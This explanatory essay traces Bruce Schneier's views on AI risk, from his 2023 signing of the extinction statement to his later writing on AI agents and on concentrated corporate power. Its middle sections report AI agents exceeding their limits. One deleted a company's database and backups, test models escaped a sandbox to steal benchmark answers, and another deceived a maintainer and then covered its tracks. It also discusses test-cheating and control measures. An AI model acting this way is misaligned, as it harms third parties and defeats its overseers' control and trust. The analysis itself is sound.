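# Bruce Schneier on catastrophic AI risk after signing the 2023 extinction statement

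## What did Schneier sign in May 2023, and what did the follow-up post say?

Bruce Schneier is an American security technologist who in 2023 was a fellow and lecturer at the Harvard Kennedy School, a school of public policy. Schneier has written books since at least 1993 but, according to the conference report *Why AIs Will Become Hackers* (2022), is known mainly for the blog *Schneier on Security* and for *Crypto-Gram*, a free monthly newsletter that reprints the blog's posts.

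On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published a one-sentence, 22-word statement about the risk of human extinction from AI. Schneier had signed it. In a blog post on 1 June, he wrote that he did not think AI posed such a risk, but thought it could do catastrophic harm to society. Whether the post contradicts his signature depends on how one reads the statement.

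### The statement and its signatories

The CAIS statement reads in full: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." It contains no probability, no account of how AI might kill everyone and no policy proposal.

CAIS left these things out on purpose. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, wanted to bring together experts who shared a general concern about powerful AI but might disagree about particular dangers or remedies, as Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, the *New York Times* article on the statement. Hendrycks said that a long menu of interventions "dilutes the message." The Columbia Journalism Review also attributed the statement's brevity to disagreement among the signatories about what the threat might look like and how to stop it.

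The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) explained the purpose of its *Statement on AI Risk* in a short preamble on the signature page. CAIS wrote that people found it hard to voice concern about "some of advanced AI's most severe risks," and that the statement was meant to make this easier. It was also meant to create common knowledge, so that experts who took those risks seriously would see how many others did too and know that everyone else could see it. The word "extinction" appears only in the sentence that people signed, not in the preamble.

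By Roose's count, more than 350 people had signed by the first day. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award (computing's highest prize) for work on neural networks, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Yann LeCun of Meta, who shared the same award, had not signed. Two other signatories came from Schneier's own field, the cryptographer Martin Hellman and Dawn Song, whom CAIS described as the most cited scholar in computer security and privacy. CAIS sorted its signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures" and put Schneier in the second group, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Bill Gates and the musician Grimes.

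CAIS itself emphasized the word "extinction." The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) was headlined "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War," and in it Hendrycks warned that future AIs "could pose a threat to human existence." News outlets also put the word in their headlines. Roose's included "Risk of Extinction," and the BBC's was *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*. MPR News' *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023) went further than the statement, opening with a call for limits so that AI models don't "take control over humans or destroy the world." The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, sent out a week later, listed CNN, Fox News and Bloomberg among the other outlets that covered the story. It also reported that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had shared the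 statement and replied that the government was "looking very carefully at this."

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly roundup of AI news, was delighted with the coverage. He wrote in *AI 14 A Very Good Sentence* that the major outlets had put the focus "squarely on exactly the right thing." It is hard to accuse the headline writers of distortion, because CAIS's own headline was at least as strong.

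### The post of 1 June

Schneier was surprised, though. *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (Schneier, 2023) starts by quoting the statement and then the *New York Times* and BBC headlines. Its title uses "catastrophic" where CAIS used "extinction." Schneier then writes, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." Schneier considers the risk similar to pandemics and nuclear war, "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to ..." and adds that this is "what I thought the statement said."

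Schneier traces this view to a keynote they gave on 25 April at the RSA Conference, a large annual meeting of the computer security industry. Schneier argued there that humanity has become too powerful for its systems of government. *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2023), the transcript of the talk, sets out three problems. First, incentives are misaligned, so what suits a small group often hurts the whole. Second, people with money and power "hack" the rules, meaning that they find loopholes in tax codes or election law and use them to defeat the rules' purpose. The third problem is scale. Governments mostly react to harm after it happens, which worked tolerably well while a single person could do only so much damage, but works much less well once one person can affect everybody through synthetic biology, or one company can change the climate.

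The passage that Schneier reproduces in the post comes from the transition between the second problem and the third. It lists "new and dangerous technologies": the internet, AI, synthetic biology, molecular nanotechnology, and nuclear weapons. Schneier told the audience that with technologies like these, misaligned incentives and hacking "can have catastrophic consequences for society." The list starts with the internet, which hardly anyone thinks will kill every human being. Schneier included AI because he was listing technologies that make bad government more harmful.

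In the follow-up post, Schneier says that when they agreed to sign, they were putting AI "in the same bucket" as pandemics and nuclear weapons. They thought the world could at least put as much effort into AI risk as it puts into future pandemics, which Schneier calls "a really low bar," presumably because the world does so little about them. If so, Schneier thought they were endorsing a modest claim about how much effort AI risk deserves relative to other risks, not a forecast. They concede that this was a mistake and that they should have "focused on the word 'extinction,' and not the relative comparisons."

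Schneier spends the rest of the post explaining what they do believe. They quote, and agree with, two passages from *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) arguing that runaway AI is remote and that the harms AI already causes are more urgent. Schneier also quotes their own 2018 book, *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, in which they were "less worried about AI" than about the technologies it grows out of, and repeats the roboticist Rodney Brooks's point that merely annoying machines will arrive well before murderous ones. Schneier adds that catastrophic risk from AI and robotics does deserve worry, because these systems act on the physical world and because one attack can defeat every system of the same type. Schneier then recommends reading David Chapman "on scary AI" and Kieran Healy on the statement, but doesn't say what they took from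 either. The post ends with "I should also learn not to sign on to group statements."

### Two readings of one sentence

Schneier read the CAIS statement as a comparison, with the emphasis on "alongside." On that reading, signing it means placing AI among the dangers that governments already treat as serious. The wording gives this some support, because it groups AI with "other societal-scale risks" and gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples. The worst pandemics on record left most people alive, so a reader who judges the scale of the risk by these examples will picture something terrible that humanity survives. That is roughly how Schneier sees the risk from AI.

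The trouble is in the first half of the statement, which refers specifically to "the risk of extinction from AI." The definite article presupposes that the risk exists, just as urging a town to reduce the risk of flooding assumes that the town can flood. A presupposition usually survives when someone denies the sentence, and this one largely did when Lazar and colleagues rejected the statement. They wrote that they were "not convinced that mitigating this risk is a global priority," but in the same paragraph they allowed that the year's advances had perhaps made it more likely that some future AI would wipe out humanity. Schneier accepted the priority but denied the risk, so his position is harder to reconcile with the statement than theirs, even though he signed it and they argued against it.

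Schneier's denial conflicts with the statement even if he meant only that extinction is very unlikely. The statement gives no probability, and a person who put the chance at one in a thousand could sign it in good faith. But in ordinary speech, "X doesn't pose a risk of Y" often means that the chance is too small to bother with, and a risk that small can't be a global priority.

The post is a little less clear-cut than its flat denial suggests. In the first passage Schneier quotes, Lazar and two colleagues write that most signatories probably think runaway AI is "a way off yet" and needs a scientific advance that nobody can foresee. Schneier agrees, but a distant danger is still a danger, and the passage leaves room for being "confident that it will someday occur." The post doesn't make clear whether Schneier thinks runaway AI will come late and not kill everyone, or didn't mean the denial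 to cover the distant future.

There is decent reason to believe Schneier's account of what they were thinking when they signed. In the RSA talk, five weeks before the statement, Schneier had already listed AI with synthetic biology and nuclear weapons, so they did not invent the grouping after seeing the headlines. Hendrycks made a comparison of effort very close to Schneier's about pandemics, remarking in the CAIS press release that the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that future AI would need "the same level of effort." But Hendrycks said this in support of a warning about human existence, which Schneier drops.

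Even so, the comparative reading is not an accurate account of the text, and Schneier doesn't defend it as one. He says he paid attention to the wrong part of the sentence, and never complains that CAIS misled him or that the wording was ambiguous.

The post is mostly a clarification, but it does retract the word "extinction." Schneier still holds that AI belongs with pandemics and nuclear war and that it deserves at least as much effort as future pandemics get. Schneier does not ask CAIS to remove their name, and their regret is about signing group statements at all. Judging from the post, Schneier could have signed without hesitation if the statement had said "catastrophe" instead. The retraction is still significant, because the word "extinction" was the point of the statement for CAIS.

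It also changes what the signature is evidence of. In its press release, CAIS presented its coalition as "establishing the risk of extinction" from advanced AI as one of the world's most important problems, and Schneier's signature doesn't support that claim. His signature does fit the preamble's looser aim of showing how many people take AI's most severe risks seriously, as well as the "general concerns about powerful A.I. systems" that Roose gives as the common ground. A single post can reveal very little about how many other signatories read the sentence as Schneier did.

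### The reprint, the later edit and the list

Schneier (2023) reprinted the post unchanged two weeks later, as the eleventh of twenty items in the *Crypto-Gram* of 15 June. Even the typing errors are the same: "one that" is missing its first letter in the quotation from Lazar and colleagues, and "are already" is run together in the one from *Click Here to Kill Everybody*. Because *Crypto-Gram* routinely reprints the blog, the identical text is only weak evidence that Schneier reconsidered the post and stood by every line. It is still some evidence, because the next item in the same issue, on open-source language models, includes a note that Schneier added on 4 June, which shows that changes made after a post first appeared could reach the newsletter.

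Schneier later added a line dated 9 September to the blog version, linking to the "excellent essay" that the Brooks quotation came from. The update left the denial and the resolution about group statements unchanged.

The Center for AI Safety still listed Schneier as a signatory in October 2024, about sixteen months after the post. A copy of the signature page from that month has "Bruce Schneier, Lecturer, Harvard Kennedy School" at around the hundredth place, between the physicist Max Tegmark and the legal scholar Martha Minow. A copy of the *Statement on AI Risk* from January 2026 shows only about fifty names, and Schneier's is not one of them. His absence doesn't indicate that he was removed, because a list that short would leave out anyone near the hundredth place, and Tegmark and Minow are missing too. Whether the full list still includes Schneier is not established.

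## Why did Schneier call AI a catastrophic risk but not an extinction risk?

Schneier argued his case in 2023 mostly by quoting other people and his own older book, so a reader has to piece the premises together. Of the four arguments that emerge, three are reasons not to fear runaway AI, meaning AI that nobody can control any longer, and one is a reason to expect catastrophe anyway.

### Reasons not to fear runaway AI

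Schneier's oldest argument is that people should worry first about the technologies from which engineers build advanced AI, namely machine learning, automation and autonomy. In his 2018 book *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, he argued that these precursors already pose most of the security risks. Hackers can attack an internet-connected car with a human at the wheel, so a driverless car adds fairly little risk. Robot soldiers likewise add little to the dangers of existing autonomous weapons.

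Schneier had said much the same at a Boston conference in 2017. According to AIwire's *Fending off AI Armageddon*, he told the audience he worried about "the near term precursor risks", not about AIs taking over the world. He added, apparently about dangerous technology in general, "I don't think this is the thing that will destroy our species." He reasoned that so many clever people were working on hard problems that "we'll be able to innovate our way out of this."

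But "most of the risks" is a count that gives every risk the same weight, even though one way to kill everybody is worse than a thousand ways to crash a car. If the extinction risk is among the few that the precursors don't pose, the argument doesn't address it.

Schneier took a second argument from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose line about annoying machines arriving before murderous ones comes from *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017), an essay against "hysteria" about AI. The premises are that dangerous machines will develop gradually from less dangerous ones, and that the less dangerous ones will cause visible trouble. Schneier concluded that "we'll see any new security risks coming long before they get here." That conclusion rules out extinction only if people who see the danger coming will be able to stop it, and Schneier didn't say in 2023 that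 they could.

The last of the three is the argument of Lazar and colleagues that runaway AI would still require an unforeseeable scientific advance, so the harms that people can already reduce should come first. The three writers also challenged the industry leaders who had signed the CAIS statement, writing that anyone who believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill us all should "immediately shut down their data centres." Their argument for putting present harms first is decent, but it is weaker as reassurance, because an advance that nobody can anticipate could also come next year.

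### Class breaks

Schneier thought AI could be catastrophic even if all of that was right. AI and robots act directly on the physical world, and they are vulnerable to class breaks, attacks that defeat every system of one type at once because they all share the same flaw. One attack can therefore do physical damage everywhere people use that type of system.

An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from ordinary unreliability. Suppose a country has a million cars of one model, and each car independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on any given day. The expected number of failures is 1,000,000 × 1/100,000, or 10 a day. The standard deviation is about 3, and a day with 30 or more failures would happen roughly once in 11,000 years, so garages can plan for the repairs.

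Suppose instead that the cars never fail by themselves but share one software flaw, and that the chance of somebody exploiting it on a given day is also 1 in 100,000. The average is still 10 failures a day, but nothing happens on 99,999 days out of 100,000, and on the remaining day all million cars fail. The average wait for such a day is about 274 years, and the chance of one within any given decade is about 3.6 percent. A country also depends on many kinds of machine. With a hundred types, each with its own flaw and the same odds, attackers would disable every machine of one type about once every three years.

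In August 2026 Schneier shared a milder, real-life case. Researchers at UC San Diego found that a car alarm installed in more than 2 million American vehicles lets any hacker within Bluetooth range unlock the car or disable its ignition. Because the attacker has to be near each car, nobody can disable 2 million of them in one morning, as hackers could if the alarms were reachable over the internet.

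Class breaks are hard to reconcile with Brooks's reassurance. Ten failures a day give some warning, but a shared flaw may show no sign for decades and then disable every affected system at once. A million stalled cars would be far less serious than everyone dying, but nothing in the argument rules out extinction. The damage depends on how much the broken class controls, and Schneier never explains why it must stay survivable.

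### What AI agents did in 2026

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks over many steps without checking back, and by 2026 companies were giving them access to real accounts and systems. In April of that year, an agent on a routine job deleted a company's database and all of its backups, as Schneier and Raghavan (2026) recount in *AIs as Modern Genies*.

The best-known incident came in July. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, with the safety filters off and internet access supposedly blocked. The models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the test answers. Hugging Face's account, which Schneier reprinted, covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The only customer content they reached was five datasets, apparently related to the test.

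*More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) describes a similar experience at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

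In a much smaller incident, an Australian called Andrew asked an agent to book gym classes, and it cancelled a stranger's place on a waiting list. Schneier and Raghavan write that the agent got its user into a full class, but in the account that Schneier quoted in August, Andrew only moved from fourth on the list to third.

Schneier calls all of this genie behavior, in which an AI completes the task in a way its user neither wanted nor intended. King Midas, for example, wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, but forgot to exclude food. Schneier argues that people always leave most of their conditions unstated, and that other people fill them in from shared context. If you ask a friend for coffee, they won't get you a coffee plantation. An AI agent may not fill in the gaps the same way, and a more capable agent can find more unexpected ways to satisfy the literal request.

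In July Schneier and Barath Raghavan proposed measuring this with a "Genie coefficient," a pun on the Gini coefficient that economists use for inequality. It would measure the gap between what a user asked for, as a reasonable person would understand it, and what the AI did. They distinguish misreading the request (the coffee plantation) from fulfilling it in a way that harms others, as when an agent books a seat on a sold-out flight by hacking the airline. They propose a family of tests for different kinds of work rather than a single formula. Designers would plant tempting shortcuts that a reasonable person would reject, score each system on its worst behavior, and weight failures by the harm they would cause. They would also have to check that the agent does its job, since one that stalls or refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

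Schneier came to dislike the phrase "going rogue." He used it in the headings of two blog posts that summer, but at the end of September he objected in *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior* (Schneier, 2026) that it "deflects the responsibility from the prompters," who are often the AI companies. He had already asked, after the Hugging Face break-in, why nobody was charging OpenAI under the main American anti-hacking law. Moody (2026) also rejects the word in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, but for a different reason, which is that it makes software sound human.

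The genie reading fits the gym and Hugging Face examples well, but it fits the British tests less well. Schneier read the institute's published prompt and judged that the models had broken no rules and had only found loopholes. Yet when someone publicly challenged the agent that was pushing malicious code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered switching to a new identity. Schneier would presumably call this another unwanted means to the assigned goal. But then genie behavior includes deceiving people to avoid getting caught, which makes the label much less reassuring.

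### Warnings and the power to act on them

Brooks appears to have been right, since the annoying machines have arrived and nothing worse has so far. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who was one of Lazar's co-authors in 2023, make this case more carefully in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They argue that the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis" because the agents' behavior became widely known while the agents were "still far from causing serious harm and incompetent at hiding their traces."

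Schneier's warnings in June included hypothetical examples, such as an agent that hacks an airline to book a flight, and he noted that as far as anyone knew, AI had not done any of this yet. Eight weeks later, he used the words "It's happened" to introduce the gym story.

Not every warning reached the public in time, though. Moody describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki as a message board and impersonated its administrator. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before anyone announced it. Schneier himself now doubts that people will foresee one kind of trouble. *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (Schneier, 2026), adapted from his August keynote at the hacker conference DEF CON, distinguishes a person who tells an AI to find loopholes in, say, the tax code from an AI that exploits loopholes by accident while doing something else. He considers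 the accidental kind worse "because we might never know it happened." He compares it to Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to cheat on emissions tests and got away with it for years. An AI told to maximize performance and pass the tests might cheat the same way without being asked, and its makers would be pleased with the result.

In the same talk, Schneier said that AI hacking of social, economic and political systems would be "a difference in kind, not just degree." If so, it's hard to maintain the argument from precursors, that older technologies already carried most of the risk.

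A bigger problem for the argument from warnings is that people may not be able to respond to them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organizations. On 9 June it released Fable, a constrained version, to the public. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it shut Fable off for everyone. In *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves*, Schneier (2026) thought the ban pointless. Other developers could get similar results from cheaper models with a better "harness," the ordinary code that connects a model to its tools, and he assumed that open-source models were less than a year behind. A delay might be useful if the world used it to work out what to do, but he called this a "species-level problem" and wrote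 that "we have no mechanism" for acting on that scale.

By the end of July Schneier had taken a harder line, calling restricted access, export controls, mandatory kill switches and a pause in AI research all "futile." Most such measures apply in only one country, and most don't cover models that people run on their own machines. In August he and Nathan Sanders went further, writing that the goal "should not be to slow" AI's improvement but to steer it away from consolidating power.

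Warning without the power to act does not by itself support what Schneier wrote in 2023. If control is futile, seeing new risks early means only that we will know about them.

Schneier's solution is defense, which doesn't require a treaty. In the July essay, he wanted defenders to have the best AI available so they could fix software before attackers got to it. He already held this view in the 2017 talk, where he said that export controls would help for "a couple of years, if that," and that people had to "tech our way out" of such problems. His optimism therefore probably never depended on governments stopping anything, so his pessimism in 2026 about control weakens it less than one might think.

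The strength of Schneier's argument depends on the danger. A company can patch its software after a break-in, and other companies can learn from it. If a disaster left nobody alive to fix the defense, the defense would have to work the first time, and Schneier hasn't argued that it would.

### How far off is the missing advance?

If early warning can't support the denial of extinction risk, that denial depends more on the claim by Lazar and colleagues that runaway AI needs some unforeseen advance. Developments since then count against that claim. In the 2017 talk, Schneier was impressed that the best computer in a recent hacking contest had beaten the worst human team, and he saw no product that he would call AI. By 2025, *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay on his website, rated AI agents as equal to elite human hackers and sometimes better, and Mythos came half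 a year later.

AI has also improved at mathematics. In a piece of 25 August 2026, listed in *Essays* (Schneier, 2026), Schneier and Kasra Rafi wrote that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians." They qualified this with "at least in the short-term" and conceded that AIs were already producing "stunning mathematical results at the level of PhD researchers." Four weeks earlier, Schneier had reported that Mythos found new attacks on two cryptographic systems, one a deliberately weakened version of the AES encryption standard.

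None of this shows that AI is about to run away, since a system can prove theorems without being able to resist the people who operate it. But Schneier described Fable as "just another incremental improvement," and at DEF CON he said the trends in AI hacking didn't "require a major breakthrough." If incremental improvements can take AI from the bottom of a hacking contest to the top, the case for thinking that runaway AI needs a larger advance is weaker than it looked in 2023, and anyone who still thinks so should say what that advance is.

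Narayanan has partly revised his view. He and Kapoor concede that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They remain "cautiously optimistic" that methods of control can keep pace, provided companies and governments invest in them.

### The reply from people who fear extinction

People who take extinction seriously can accept nearly everything Schneier says about genies. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the AI safety community has mostly viewed the incidents as signs that agents will learn to reason covertly, which will make it harder to ensure they do what people want, and that losses of control will become more common and more damaging as agents improve. Someone who holds this view could reply to Brooks that a more capable agent won't get caught editing its own history as a clumsy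 one does, so the visible warnings may stop at about the time they matter most.

Schneier's own account of genies strengthens this reply. He and Raghavan mention the paper-clip maximizer, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI, told to make as many paper clips as possible, turns the whole world into them. They call it "the ultimate golem genie," after the clay guardian of Jewish legend that went to unreasonable lengths to protect its community. This puts the classic extinction scenario on the same scale as the gym booking. The two differ in how much the AI can do, and that keeps increasing.

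Schneier has not answered this directly. The closest he has come is a prediction, again with Raghavan, that AI will get better at avoiding genie behavior, as it has at resisting prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads. The prediction has some support in figures Schneier quoted, which show that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 model 2.0 percent of the time, down from 5.5 percent for its predecessor. But he also says that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, and a small failure rate is acceptable only for failures that people survive. Kapoor and Narayanan have a better answer. They reject the assumption that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself, because it has to do its damage by some particular route, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and people can build defenses against each one.

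Schneier may also be less interested in what AI does by itself. He wrote in September that he was "much more worried about human hackers enhanced with this technology" than about the technology acting autonomously. That is hard to reconcile with his DEF CON talk, where he ranked AIs that hack by accident as the worse danger. But in the talk he was comparing them with a narrower group, people who use AI to find loopholes in tax codes and financial regulations.

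Schneier has recently said explicitly that slowing AI down won't work and shouldn't be the goal. No equally plain statement from him about extinction in 2025 or 2026 has come to light, and his 2025 endorsement of a book about the danger doesn't settle what he thinks. His March 2026 essay with Sanders refers to "the overhanging specter of the existential risks" without indicating whether those risks are real. His closest statement is in the Genie coefficient essay, where he and Raghavan write that no AI can yet turn the world's factories over to making paper clips.

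## Why does Schneier put present harms and concentrated power first?

In the passage Schneier endorsed in June 2023, Lazar and two colleagues gave two reasons for not putting runaway AI first. The first was that existing systems are "already causing much more concentrated harm." The second was about power. They expected AI to widen inequality and, in the hands of "power-hungry governments and unscrupulous corporations," to reduce people's freedom. Schneier also quoted a line from his 2018 book in which he regarded fear of AI as "a mirror of our own society." The concern about power has since come to dominate his political writing about AI.

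### The three factions

Almost four months later, Schneier made the case at length in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, which the *New York Times* published on 28 September 2023. Harvard Kennedy School lists him as the only author, but the essay uses "we," and his co-author was almost certainly Nathan Sanders, an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center who had written with him about public AI that June. The essay's thesis is that the debate about AI is really a contest over power and resources between camps that Schneier calls doomsayers, reformers and warriors.

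Schneier counts Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the doomsayers, who fear that a superintelligent AI will kill or enslave everyone. He grants that they are sincere and that nobody should dismiss their scenarios out of hand, but he doesn't think the scenarios should set the agenda, partly because, like Brooks, he expects early warnings. He also points out that many of these researchers are still building AI at full speed, which he takes to show that a pause is unrealistic.

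The reformers worry about what AI does now, such as making racist policing worse, marking down women's résumés, and relying on badly paid contractors in Kenya for traumatic work. Schneier agrees with nearly all of this. He offers nothing to support the headline's claim that the reformers crave power.

The warriors talk about terrorists and about losing an arms race with China. Schneier accepts that some of them have real security concerns, but he thinks AI research is too international for any country to monopolize, and he suspects that others just want money. He writes that Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg were backing rules that would be expensive to follow, which would protect large companies from start-ups.

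Schneier does not mention in the essay that he, like Hinton, Bengio and Altman, had signed the CAIS statement in May. The omission matters because he tells readers to look at who is speaking and what drives them. It is also awkward because he describes the doomsayers as believing that AI could destroy humanity "or pose a risk on par with nukes," and he had compared the risk to nuclear war himself in June.

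The essay's arguments can be judged without knowing anything about the people involved, and they vary in quality. The argument about regulation is good, because compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones, and big American companies were at the time asking European lawmakers to exempt their general-purpose AI from the strictest rules. The argument about researchers who keep building is weaker, because it shows only that stopping is hard, not that the danger is small.

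The claims about motives are weaker still. Schneier associates the doomsayers with the disgraced cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried and with longtermism, a philosophy that puts great weight on the far future. He repeats what Elon Musk "reportedly believes" about who should have children, and what is "widely believed" about the climate change views of Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded AI safety centers. This is hearsay, and even if it were all true, it would not be evidence about whether AI can kill everyone. A suspect motive is some reason to doubt an executive who asks lawmakers to trust him, but it is no reason to reject an argument.

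The three camps also leave out people who belong in more than one. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (October 2023), Bengio warned that nobody could yet guarantee control of superhuman AI, and he also called for action to protect democracy and human rights. Schneier would have been another example if he had mentioned signing the extinction statement.

His remedies mostly targeted companies. He wanted governments to strengthen the rules already known to limit corporate power, require more transparency during AI development, and hold companies legally accountable for their AI. He also proposed an AI public option, a publicly directed project that would compete with commercial AI. The name comes from American health care, where a public option is a government insurance plan people could choose instead of a private one.

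### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Schneier wrote in the *Times* that people must not let doomsday scenarios "strategically distract from more immediate concerns," but he gave no evidence that such scenarios had done so. In the same essay he wrote that our civilization is surely "big enough to tackle more than one problem at a time," which is the obvious reply to the distraction claim.

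*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks a common version of the claim into steps, each of which needs its own evidence. For instance, talk of extinction supposedly increases hype and investment, and the hype supposedly draws attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rush to build AI then made people worry about extinction.

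The most direct test comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read the headlines and opening text of five articles about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing existential and immediate harms. The May and June studies also asked how likely those harms were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

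In the February and June studies, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, although the June increase was not significant once the researchers corrected for running many tests. People in the June study considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

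One result points the other way. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, with a corrected p-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff. When Hoes and Gilardi asked again in June with a larger sample, the ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. They had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so an occasional result close to the cutoff is not surprising, and the June result is more reliable.

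In the best test of the distraction claim so far, reading about extinction didn't seem to make people care less about bias or lost jobs. But Schneier was also worried about lawmakers, who have limited time. A legislature could neglect present harms even if every voter still cared about them, and an experiment in which people read five headlines once can't detect that. Nobody has properly tested the effect on lawmakers, which matters most to Schneier. Hoes was more careful than the paper's title when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense" of attention to present ones. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the effect on funding and regulators as an open question.

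Schneier's emphasis on present harms has better support as political advice. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They concluded that warnings about extinction had not produced sustained public pressure, while concern rose when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health. This is useful to people campaigning about present harms, but it also makes it less plausible that talk of extinction has been distracting the public from those harms.

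### From corporate power to public ownership

In October 2025 Schneier and Sanders published *Rewiring Democracy*, a book about how AI is changing politics, government and citizenship. In their summary of the book, *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025), they say that AI can work for or against the public interest. It could help legislators rely less on lobbyists when writing laws, for example, but Schneier says he could describe its uses for authoritarians in equal detail.

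By June 2026 Schneier and his co-author were stating the book's conclusion more bluntly, writing in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) that AI's most urgent risk was the concentration of power, wealth and control among "tech oligarchs." Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the federal government take half the stock of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They shared Sanders's goals but preferred their own proposal, a public option, which they defined as models "run by public institutions under democratic control" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

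Schneier and Sanders (2026) went further on 9 July in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, calling the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies "the greatest existential risk facing society today." They are using "existential" for a threat to self-government rather than human extinction, and they don't compare its odds or damage with those of a pandemic or runaway AI. They also discuss what the companies are after. American firms were spending about three-quarters of a trillion dollars on data centers that year, but Schneier and Sanders think the real prize is the value of entire industries, from software to law. They therefore wanted opponents of data centers to also campaign for state regulation, a tax on AI computation and limits on money in politics.

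In the July essay, Schneier and Sanders also return to the distraction claim. Political groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI had spent millions on opposite sides of "AI safety" in a New York congressional primary. Schneier and Sanders argue that both companies profit from the idea that their products are dangerously powerful, and call the companies' positions "more marketing than principled concern about safety." Campaign spending is closer to the evidence the distraction claim needs, because candidates can discuss only so many issues. But a company can profit from a warning that is true. Later that month, Schneier wrote about OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, an incident that is hard to explain as marketing.

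*Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026), published on 11 August, classes mixing up facts and falling for stupid tricks as technological problems. It treats who benefits from AI, who pays for its energy and whether it takes publishers' content as questions of incentives. Suppose an AI assistant saves a doctor time. With the same technology, the doctor could spend longer with each patient, or the managers could give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors.

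The distinction is useful, but the two kinds of problem are sometimes hard to separate. Sanders and Schneier classify chatbot flattery as a technological problem, but they blame it on developers who choose to please their users. They propose stronger antitrust enforcement, higher taxes on profits and duties to people other than majority shareholders, among other reforms. These would affect such problems only indirectly. Their example of a better approach is Apertus, an AI model that Swiss public institutions built using licensed data, public computers and hydropower.

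Three days later, Schneier's blog carried a more radical proposal. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) wanted the government to take over both companies if investors gave up on them, whereas a public option would leave private companies in business. They thought investors could give up because models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and compete with free ones that are nearly as good. Under their plan, national laboratories overseen by Congress would develop the models, and the computing would become a locally or regionally owned utility, like water or electricity. Researchers' pay would be in line with the civil service, and the laboratories would aim for useful AI instead of artificial general intelligence, which they call a "fanciful" and "anti-social" goal.

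Schneier had mostly written about companies until October, when he and the political scientist Seva Gunitsky turned to dictators in *The AI Autocrat*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. As Gunitsky (2026) explains in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, a dictator normally has to choose between able subordinates, who might overthrow him, and loyal ones, who govern badly. AI seems to offer a way out because it can monitor or replace officials. A Chinese system called Zero Trust checked records in over 150 state databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offenses such as embezzlement. The officials it monitored pushed back, probably because it worked too well, and local governments started to abandon it in 2019.

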